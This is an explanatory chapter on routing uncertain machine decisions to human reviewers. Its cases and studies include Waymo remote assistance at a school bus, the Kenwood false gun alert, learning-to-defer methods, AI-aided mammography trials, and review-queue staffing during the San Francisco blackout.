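According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car travelling east was the first vehicle to stop for a westbound school bus loading students. Three cars then passed the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo car before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove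 past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't explain what the agent saw or why the agent answered "No". The NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

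Waymo's cars had already had a problem with school buses for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that some cars had stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be blocking it, and moved off to get out of its way. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident. The update was supposed to make the cars prioritise staying stopped for a bus with active signals over getting out of its way. The order of events in January suggests that the agent's answer, rather than the earlier problem, released the car.

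The violations continued after the update. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by the time Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply with the district's request to stop running at pick-up and drop-off times. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that Waymo refused and that the NTSB added an incident from 25 March to its investigation.

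In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had counted happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. None of these accounts shows how many of the other incidents involved a remote agent, so the January case can't be used to estimate how often agents make this mistake.

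### What the wrong answer shows

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent could truthfully answer "No" because the vehicle was something else, or because it was a school bus with its signals off. An agent who recognised the bus but couldn't see any lights might also choose "No", even though the car should stay where it is in that case.

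The picture may also have been misleading. A still image or a jerky video can catch a flashing light while it is off, and a stop arm is hard to see from some angles. The agent might also have seen other cars driving past and assumed that the bus wasn't loading. Each possibility would call for a different fix, so investigators need to know exactly what was on the agent's screen.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent probably had a licence, because the agent was in Michigan and the office's report says that Waymo's agents without American licences work overseas. A frozen or badly delayed video could explain the error, but an ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds wouldn't, since the stop arms were still out when the car moved.

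The office also argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice, and it does show a limit to those assurances. A car can reject a suggested path when its own sensors detect a cyclist in the way. In Austin, the car asked about something its own system was uncertain of, so it may have had little else to check the answer against. It could still check that the road was clear, but passing a stopped school bus is illegal and dangerous even on a clear road, because a child may run out from behind the bus.

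A calculation with invented numbers shows why one answer may not be enough to release a car. Suppose a car stops 1,000 times, each time with a camera-based estimate of a 90% chance that the signals are active. If that estimate is accurate, the signals are active at 900 of the stops. Suppose also that agents wrongly answer "No" at 2% of those 900 stops and correctly answer "No" at 95% of the other 100. They then give 18 wrong "No" answers and 95 correct ones, so a car that receives a "No" still has a 16% chance (18 in 113) of facing active signals.

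If the car initially put the chance that the bus is loading at 50%, a "No" would lower it to about 2%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much worse it is to pass a loading bus than to wait for it to leave. If passing is 1,000 times worse, the car should go only when the chance is below about 0.1%. A "Yes" needs much less scrutiny because it only keeps the car where it is.

An agent's answer shouldn't release the car in a case like this unless the car's own evidence also supports moving. The car can wait until it sees the stop arms fold in or the bus drive away. If the bus has broken down with its arms out, a more senior agent can take over after a few minutes.

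### Kenwood High School, 2025: a cancelled alert

A correct answer is useless if it doesn't reach the people who need it. On 20 October 2025, gun-detection software linked to the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student who was holding a bag of crisps. In a letter to families, the principal wrote that school administrators received the alert at about 7 pm, and that the district's safety department reviewed and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon.

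The principal hadn't realised the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him, but found no weapon. The county police said the officers had responded appropriately to the information they had at the time.

The software had accepted the image and labelled it as a possible gun, so the reviewers were checking a detection, not a rejected input. They reached the right answer. The failure came afterwards, when the principal acted on the alert without knowing it had been cancelled.

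The verdict must reach everyone who learned of the flag. At Kenwood, that would have meant telling the principal immediately and, if the principal had already passed the alert on, also telling the school's officer and the precinct. Software can cancel the alert on the original recipients' screens, but it can't reach people who were told by phone. Anyone who passes on an alert therefore has to pass on the cancellation, and should check the alert's current status before calling the police.

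A school could avoid the problem by showing alerts only to a reviewer until they are confirmed. This would delay the response to a real gun, so the school might prefer to warn administrators at once and mark the alert "unconfirmed". It would then have to decide in advance what the administrators may do before the review is finished. If the alert is false, locking a door is easy to undo, but sending armed police to a teenager is much more dangerous.

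### Designing the question and the answer

The Austin and Kenwood cases suggest several improvements, although neither tested them. The question's wording is the easiest to change. The system could ask the agent to choose a description of the scene, with each description leading to a fixed action, instead of asking one question about a school bus with active signals.

| Agent's answer | What the car does |
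|---|---|
| School bus, lights flashing or stop arm out | Stays stopped |
| School bus, lights off and stop arm in | Moves only if its own cameras agree |
| Not a school bus | Checks again for lights and stop arms before moving |
| Cannot tell | Stays stopped and asks for more help |

These options take slightly longer to read than "Yes" and "No", but the delay usually doesn't matter when the car is stopped. They also make the log more useful, because a wrong answer shows whether the agent misjudged the vehicle or its signals.

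The agent needs evidence suited to the question. For flashing lights, the agent needs several seconds of video at a steady frame rate, with a visible clock so a frozen picture is noticeable. A close-up of the stop arm would help too. Zoox shows its agents what the car sees and hears and what it plans to do. Motional's cars also send a proposed plan. Showing the plan first saves time but may make the agent more inclined to approve it. If the agent has to identify something, it is safer to ask before showing the plan.

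The "cannot tell" option works only if agents are free to use it. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures its agents on completed requests and how long they take. If a company counts "cannot tell" as a failure or a slow answer, agents will have a reason to guess. A company can check for this by occasionally sending agents recorded scenes in which the signals are hidden and counting how many choose "cannot tell".

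A second agent can catch some of the first agent's mistakes. In the calculation above, a car with a 90% chance of facing active signals still had a 16% chance after one "No". If a second agent made mistakes independently and also answered "No", the chance would fall to about 0.4%. But if the second agent watched the same poor video and repeated half of the first agent's wrong "No" answers, it would fall only to about 9%. The second agent should therefore review a different camera angle or a later clip without seeing the first answer. To limit the extra work, the company can reserve second reviews for answers that would release a car from a cautious default.

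The designer also has to decide whether the agent or the car's software has final authority. A sensible rule is to let either one keep a stopped car from moving. The agent may be able to interpret a scene that the software can't, and the software has newer information about what is in the car's path. Some cars will get stuck under this rule, and the company will then have to send someone. Motional leaves the car safely stopped in such cases and may send field staff.

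Permission to move should also expire. Claims Journal reports that one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and the officer was then briefly obstructed. The report doesn't give enough detail to identify the exact error, but an instruction that was right when a person gave it can be wrong a few seconds later. A remote agent's answer should include the time of the picture it was based on, and the car should send a new request if the scene has changed since then.

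## Sending cases to a specialist who decides later

A stopped car needs an answer in seconds, but many rejected inputs can wait for hours or weeks. A hospital can add a doubtful X-ray to a specialist's reading list, and a crop app can send a photo of a leaf to a plant pathologist. In deferral, the system hands the case to a person, and that person's decision stands. The extra time allows for choosing someone who knows the subject well, as long as the case doesn't get worse in the meantime.

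### Why low confidence is not enough

Many systems refer a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is low. This helps only if the person is more likely than the model to be right about that case. A faint shadow on an X-ray may lower the model's score and also confuse a radiologist, so the referral would waste the radiologist's time. A system may also fail to refer a case that a specialist would almost never get wrong, because the model is fairly confident about it.

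*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) compared ways of dividing cases between a model and people. The simplest method scored each case's uncertainty as m(1 − m), where m is the model's output between 0 and 1, so uncertainty peaks at 0.5. Sending the most uncertain cases to people worked better than using only the model or only people. The gains were larger when separate algorithms predicted the model's errors and people's errors. Low confidence therefore helps identify cases to send to a person, but the system also needs an estimate of how well the person would do.

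### The learning-to-defer objective

Learning to defer builds that estimate into the training. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the objective that most later work uses. For each case, the system pays

(1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × ([person wrong] + c),

where r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. Each bracket is 1 if the words in it are true and 0 otherwise. The fee c covers the person's time and any harm from waiting, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Training looks for the classifier and the deferral rule that make the average payment as small as possible.

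As in Chow's rule, the model's expected loss when it decides alone is 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the probability that its top class is right. Deferring has an expected loss of 1 − s(x) + c, where s(x) is the probability that the specialist is right and c is the loss added by deferring. The system should therefore defer when s(x) − c > p(x).

The two invented cases below use a fee of 0.05.

| | Faint shadow | Unusual fracture |
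|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of being right | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Specialist's chance of being right | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Cost if the model decides | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Cost if the system defers | 0.38 + 0.05 = 0.43 | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 |
| Cheaper choice | Model decides | Defer |

A confidence threshold of 0.8 would wrongly defer the shadow and wrongly keep the fracture. Neither option is good for the shadow, though, and a different kind of scan might be better than both. Deferring the fracture is worthwhile only while the penalty for deferring stays below 0.08. If the patient had to wait a week in pain for the specialist, the penalty could easily exceed that.

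Besides setting the fee, a designer can count a specialist's mistake as more or less serious than the model's. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) does this by multiplying the specialist's error by a weight. Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a specialist who has information that the model lacks, as the Thai eye specialists did when they looked at unusable retinal photographs alongside the patients' records.

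### Training the rule with the classifier or adding it later

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together by adding a "defer" output to the network's classes. Each training example consists of an image, the correct label and the person's label. Training raises the score of the correct class, and also raises the "defer" score if the person was right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each class's score approaches its true probability divided by 1 + s(x), where s(x) is the probability that the person is right, and the "defer" score approaches s(x)/(1 + s(x)). Ignoring the fee, the fracture would get 0.90/1.98 = 0.45 for the model's class and 0.98/1.98 = 0.49 for "defer", so the system would defer.

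Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier specialise in cases that people handle poorly. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of two groups of patients and a classifier that can only draw a straight boundary between two diagnoses. The specialist is always right about the larger group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and separates the diagnoses in neither. One trained with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the specialist and fit the smaller one well. Mozannar and Sontag expect the benefit to be greatest when the model is small or data are scarce, since a large network with plenty of data may be able to fit both groups.

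Later work found problems with sharing one set of scores between classes and people, especially when there are several specialists. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, showed that the original method multiplies the strength of each training update by one plus the number of specialists who were right. With three specialists who usually agree, an easy image can therefore produce an update four times as strong as an image that all three got wrong. As a result, adding a redundant specialist can make the classifier worse. Another method rewards only one correct specialist per image and lowers the others' scores, so the system may stop using someone who is the best choice for a rare condition. Montreuil and colleagues instead give each specialist a separate output. On a standard set of small clothing pictures, this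 beat the original method in all 36 matched comparisons.

A hospital often can't retrain its classifier, because the model belongs to a supplier or is too expensive to change. It can still add a deferral rule to the fixed model. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early medical example. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) describes the method as tuning a range of confidence scores within which a person makes the diagnosis. The range doesn't have to be centred on the model's least certain score, so it can account for where people do better than the model. But the method always treats two images with the same score the same way, even if a specialist would find one easy and the other nearly impossible. Newer rules can also use the image itself or the kind of finding.

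An added rule gives up the benefit of a classifier that specialises, but it is easier to inspect and replace. This is useful because a reviewer's accuracy can change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) handles such changes by letting s(x) vary with the date.

### Cases unlike the training data

Both kinds of rule learn from cases with known answers. They use how often the model and the specialist were right about past images to estimate how accurate each will be on similar new ones. An unfamiliar input has no similar past cases to base these estimates on, but the rule may still produce confident ones and let the model decide.

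Wundram and Baumgartner tested a milder version of this problem on about 101,000 retinal photographs, of which about 3% showed glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. They compared two learned deferral methods with five that defer when a measure of the model's uncertainty is high. If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the rest should rise as it defers more. With the learned methods, accuracy rose at first but began to fall once one method deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One of the two had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images showing glaucoma, whether or not the classifier would have got them right.

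When Wundram and Baumgartner added random noise to the photographs, the shortcut method did even worse, and accuracy on the remaining images fell at every deferral rate. The best uncertainty method, SWAG, still worked on the noisy images. It samples slightly different versions of the trained network and measures how much their answers vary. Another uncertainty method, Monte Carlo dropout, failed even on clean images, so measuring uncertainty isn't automatically safer.

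This study is limited as evidence about deferring to people because its learned methods used a fixed penalty for deferral instead of records of doctors' answers. It therefore tested learned rejection more than learning to defer as Mozannar and Sontag define it. The noisy photographs were also degraded rather than unfamiliar. On photographs from a camera that wasn't used for the training data, none of the classifiers worked well enough to compare deferral methods meaningfully.

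A system therefore needs a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, which runs before the deferral rule or overrides it. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives an example from environmental monitoring, where a rule fitted on known rivers may estimate a low risk of error on a new river. Its method measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. If the distance is greater than for 95% of the training examples, it sets the model's estimated risk of error to at least one half.

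Suppose an error costs $20 and an expert's opinion costs $2. If the model's risk of error is one half, its decision costs at least $10 on average, so the system defers if the expert is reliable. If the expert is right on 80% of such inputs, deferring costs at most $2 + 0.2 × $20 = $6. The 80% is a guess, because nobody has measured the expert's accuracy on new kinds of input.

The paper calls this step a conditional fail-safe, "not a robustness guarantee". The step doesn't help if an input looks ordinary but the right answer has changed, or if the distance test misses the difference, as could happen with the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment. A distance limit of this kind also sends about 5% of ordinary inputs to a person, a significant workload for a system that handles thousands of images a day.

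### Three-way routing on chest X-rays

Most studies of learning to defer have simulated the person's answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The AI and the radiologists had estimated the probability of each of 14 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart.

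Researchers tested classic deferral, in which a rule assigns each case to either the AI or an unaided radiologist. They also tested adding a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's answer. AI assistance helped the radiologists with some findings and not with others, so a rule that provides it selectively could do better than one that always or never does.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the best version of each rule. The X-rays described above are from Collab-CXR.

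| Dataset | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Classic deferral | Three-way routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
| CheXpert (partly simulated) | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| VinDr-CXR (partly simulated) | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

On the real readings, three-way routing reduced errors from about 8% to 2.5% while deferring 38% of cases, but classic deferral brought no improvement. For the two larger datasets, the researchers had radiologists' real answers but simulated the answers of the AI and the aided radiologists by flipping correct answers with a probability that depended on the finding. Classic deferral helped on these datasets, but real errors may not follow such a simple pattern.

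Sun and colleagues calculated the radiologists' accuracy by pooling their answers into a single artificial reader, because different combinations of radiologists had read different images. A hospital would normally send the case to one radiologist, who might be less accurate than the pool. Most findings are also absent from most chest X-rays, so a reader can miss a lot of disease and still get a high percentage of answers correct.

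### When the name of the finding is enough

The most surprising result is that the rule needed no information about the image. A small neural network given only the name of the finding reached 97.5% accuracy, and adding the AI's output made no difference. Adding general image features reduced accuracy to 93–94%, and features adapted to each finding brought it back to 96–97%.

A rule that receives only the name of a finding, such as "fracture", has to treat every X-ray the same way for that finding. It amounts to a 14-row table of who should answer for each finding. The gain therefore came from consistent differences between the readers, such as the AI being better at one finding and people at another. The rule had no access to the image, so it couldn't recognise a difficult X-ray or respond to blur or a disease outside the 14 findings.

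Some of the differences might not require routing. If the AI reports a certain finding too readily, raising the cut-off for that finding could remove many of its errors. This would be worth trying first because it needs no extra work from radiologists.

The result also changes what the 38% means. If it counts individual questions about findings, as the accuracy figures do, a rule based only on names would send about five of the 14 questions to a person for every X-ray. A radiologist would still have to open every image, so the rule may save some time but wouldn't remove 62% of the X-rays from the reading list. When the task is to outline something, dividing up the image could save more. For example, *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sends only the doubtful regions of a medical image to an expert for correction.

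The failure of classic deferral is harder to explain. The AI was better at some findings and people were better at others, so a 14-row table assigning each finding to one or the other should have beaten both. Sun and colleagues suspect that their rule overfitted the small dataset. If so, the problem may be the training method rather than two-way routing itself. A designer can check this easily by building the table by hand from measured accuracies. If a more complicated deferral rule can't beat the table on new images, there is little reason to use it.

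### Breast screening by risk score

Breast-screening programmes have tested a related kind of routing on far more people. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, although most show no cancer. An AI risk score can help decide which mammograms need the most attention. The score estimates how suspicious a mammogram looks but, unlike a learning-to-defer rule, doesn't estimate how well a radiologist would read it.

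In PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, the AI used its score to tag 56.7% of examinations as normal and to prepare an alert, called the safety net, for the most suspicious 1.5% (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The remaining 42% or so got no label, which makes them similar to rejected inputs. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the AI never decided a case by itself.

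The safety net appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination normal that the AI rated suspicious. It then marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. This order is sensible because the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the AI's. Among the women screened with AI support, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

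After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. With AI support, they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7% and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

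The adjustment was needed because PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some read the normal-tagged examinations in it and then switched to their old software for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the data and checked the result in several ways, but a randomised trial wouldn't need this correction.

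MASAI, a Swedish trial, did randomise women, and it used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share with a single reader at about 90%. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44.2% the trial measured.

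MASAI's final results include interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They are the best available measure of what a screening programme misses. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). The table also includes the trial's detection rates, from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

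| | PRAIM, Germany | MASAI, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Radiologists chose whether to use AI | Randomised |
| Women analysed | 461,818 | 105,915 |
| Low-scoring examinations | Tagged normal; two radiologists | One radiologist |
| High-scoring examinations | Alert if a radiologist judges them normal; two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
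| Interval cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | Follow-up still needed | 1.55 and 1.76 |
| Reduction in readings | 56.7% if nobody read the normal-tagged examinations (calculated) | 44.2% (measured) |

The trial doesn't establish that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, as AusDoc's headline says. The ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a modest increase. The trial was designed to show that interval cancers wouldn't rise by more than 20%, and the results showed this. The evidence on sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

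These results are good evidence that a risk score can direct radiologists' time without increasing the number of cancers missed overall. They don't show that the routing caused the extra detections. Using one reader instead of two wouldn't normally increase detection, so the gain in MASAI probably came from the AI's help with reading. Some of the extra cancers might also never have caused harm. In PRAIM, most of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that hasn't spread into surrounding tissue and doesn't always progress.

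A risk score can also select women for another scan. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that women given the extra scan in the Swedish MRI trial had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure".

### Unfamiliar mammograms

Neither PRAIM nor MASAI tested how the AI handles unfamiliar images. A risk score has no value that marks an image as unlike the training data. A rare tumour that looks different from the cancers in that data could therefore get a low score and receive less attention when it needs more.

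In PRAIM, radiologists using AI support found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues don't classify the cancers by cause, so some may have been unlike the AI's training examples and others just faint. The count also leaves out any cancers that the radiologists missed, which is why the later interval cancers matter.

The overall rates can't show how well AI-supported screening handles unfamiliar cases, because such cases are rare. If one woman in 20,000 had a kind of tumour that the AI always scores as low risk, each group in the MASAI trial would contain two or three such women. Even if AI-supported screening missed all of them and ordinary screening found them all, the difference would be too small to detect among the 80 to 95 interval cancers in each group.

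In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram and could notice something strange whatever its score. The scenario calculated for PRAIM, in which nobody reads the examinations tagged normal, would remove that protection. Before a programme automates those decisions, it needs a separate test for unfamiliar images and a random audit of accepted images.

Thresholds can need recalibrating even when the images are of a familiar kind. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites of England's National Health Service. The AI had performed well on 115,973 older mammograms from five screening services, but the new images differed enough that the researchers had to recalibrate its thresholds. The trial run didn't affect patients' care, but in a live system the same shift could have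 sent far too many or far too few cases to radiologists.

England began a much larger trial of AI-aided screening in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The larger sample will give better estimates for smaller groups of women, but a tumour that affects one in 20,000 would still appear only about 35 times.

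### Unequal deferral

A deferral rule may send some groups of patients to a specialist much more often than others. Suppose a skin-disease app was trained on few pictures of dark skin, and defers 30% of patients with dark skin but only 10% of those with light skin. If the specialist takes three weeks to answer, patients with dark skin are three times as likely to have to wait that long. But if the specialist is more accurate than the app, those who wait also get better answers, so equal deferral rates are not always the right goal.

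It is worse if the app is wrongly confident in its diagnoses of patients with dark skin, because it then defers few of them and misdiagnoses many. Their low deferral rate looks like good service until someone checks the accepted cases.

Madras and colleagues (2018) trained a deferral system with a penalty intended to make the rates of false positives and false negatives similar across groups. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, point out that this method requires each new patient's group, which a clinic may not know. Their system, PecMan, trains a separate predictor for each group. For a new patient, another network uses only the image to set how much weight each predictor and the clinician get.

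Zhang and colleagues report that PecMan achieved better combinations of accuracy, equality between groups and clinician workload than methods that treat fairness and deferral separately. PecMan needs group labels during training, so it can't protect groups those labels don't record. It also can't remove the trade-off between fairness and coverage. If specialists can review only 100 cases a day, sending them more patients from one group means sending fewer from another.

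Deferral rates can also differ between diseases. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral rules on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Each rule was set to defer 10% of all cases, but they deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases. The highest figure came from a plain confidence threshold, so the imbalance isn't limited to learned rules.

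This may be good for patients, since a person checks more of the dangerous cases. But it also changes the mix of cases the specialist sees. At a deferral rate of 45%, collapsed lungs would make up about 14% of the deferred images, compared with 3% of all images.

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix affects people's judgement by asking 226 online participants to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. After a long run of the same answer, participants in the unbalanced groups were more likely to switch to a wrong one, perhaps because they expected a more even mix.

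The participants weren't specialists, and nobody told them what mix to expect, so the effect may be smaller among radiologists. It still undermines the learning-to-defer objective's assumption that a person's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers. The designer should measure specialists' performance on the mix of cases that the rule will send them. The records should include, for each patient group, the deferral rate, the waiting time, and the error rates among both accepted and deferred cases.

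## Staffing the review queue and keeping reviewers accurate

Rejected inputs that need human review wait in a queue. How long they wait depends on how many arrive, how long each one takes to review and how many reviewers are on duty. A late answer can be as useless as a wrong one, so the designer has to plan for both speed and accuracy.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

On average, the number of busy reviewers equals the arrival rate multiplied by the handling time. If 800 cases arrive per hour and each takes 30 seconds, that is 800 × 30 / 3,600, or about 6.7 reviewers. Six reviewers would fall further behind every hour, while seven could keep up on average but would have so little spare time that they would recover slowly from each small rush.

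A formula that A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges gives the share of cases that wait longer than a time T:

C × e^(−(N − a)T/h)

N is the number of reviewers, a is the average number busy, h is the average handling time, and C is the chance that all reviewers are busy when a new case arrives. The table applies the formula to 800 cases an hour at 30 seconds each.

| Reviewers | Chance that all are busy | Average wait | Cases waiting over 30 seconds |
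|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86% | 78 seconds | 62% |
| 8 | 53% | 12 seconds | 14% |
| 9 | 31% | 4 seconds | 3% |
| 10 | 17% | 1.6 seconds | 0.6% |

If the system can tolerate a wait of 30 seconds, ten reviewers would meet that limit in more than 99% of cases. They would also be idle a third of the time, which can look wasteful to their employer.

Erlang's formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but rejected inputs often don't, because one event can trigger rejections from many cameras or vehicles at once.

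Suppose the ten reviewers, who can clear 1,200 cases an hour, receive 2,400 an hour for half an hour. The queue reaches 600 cases, and the last case to arrive in the surge waits 30 minutes. Arrivals then return to 800 an hour, so the backlog shrinks by only 400 cases an hour and takes another hour and a half to clear. The 2,400 cases that arrive over the full two hours wait an average of 15 minutes, and half of them arrive after the surge has ended.

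To keep the longest wait below W in a surge that lasts for a time D, the team must be able to clear at least

surge rate × D / (D + W).

With a five-minute limit, the team in the example must review 2,400 × 30/35, or about 2,060, cases an hour, which takes 18 reviewers. A 30-second limit takes 20 reviewers, twice the normal team.

### San Francisco, 2025: thousands of dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But they sometimes sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

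Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, requests to agents rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stayed at intersections while waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back. Service resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

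Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest, about 60. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the number of cars waiting for an agent.

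The city described the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of the 42 incidents, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

Three incidents affected the fire department:

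- At 2:20 pm, firefighters reached the burning substation and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car fully blocked a street near a building fire. A dispatcher who had called Waymo was still on hold at 5:53 pm, 21 minutes after the city first told driverless-car companies to avoid the area.

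The blackout also overloaded a second queue, Waymo's hotline for first responders, which took reports of cars in the way. City staff called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

That queue should have been easy to staff. Thirty-one calls in five hours is about six an hour, which two or three people with no other duties could probably have answered promptly. Other callers may have been using the line too, but reserving a few people for emergency calls is a small burden compared with delaying an ambulance. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without an effective response.

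### Why the requests outran the staff

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the waiting times, but a rough calculation suggests that a shortage of agents wasn't the whole problem. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At 30 seconds per request, Waymo's 70 or so on-duty agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour. Even if every crossing had required an answer, the full team would have needed less than an hour to respond to them all.

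The agents had other cities to serve, and a stuck car may have sent several requests, but the gap is still large. Perhaps each request took minutes instead of seconds, only some agents were certified for it, or the software distributed the work badly. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies driverless cars, raised the last possibility soon after the blackout. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that companies lack good systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there are too many, and that this can make delays compound beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

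Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting. To break up such a jam, the software has to identify which car to free first.

Most of the requests probably came from false rejections. Waymo told the commission that its cars can confidently recognise inactive signals in most contexts, and the agents were confirming what the cars had already detected. Such a safeguard can block streets when hundreds of cars use it at once, even if it causes little delay when only a few do.

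Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests for help with dark traffic lights, and its staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at a city hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

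Rejections with the same cause tend to arrive together, and a single response can resolve them all. If a smeared lens makes a waste-sorting camera reject every item, someone should wipe the lens rather than have reviewers identify the items one by one. The review software should therefore group cases by location, time and type of question, and alert a supervisor when one group grows unusually fast.

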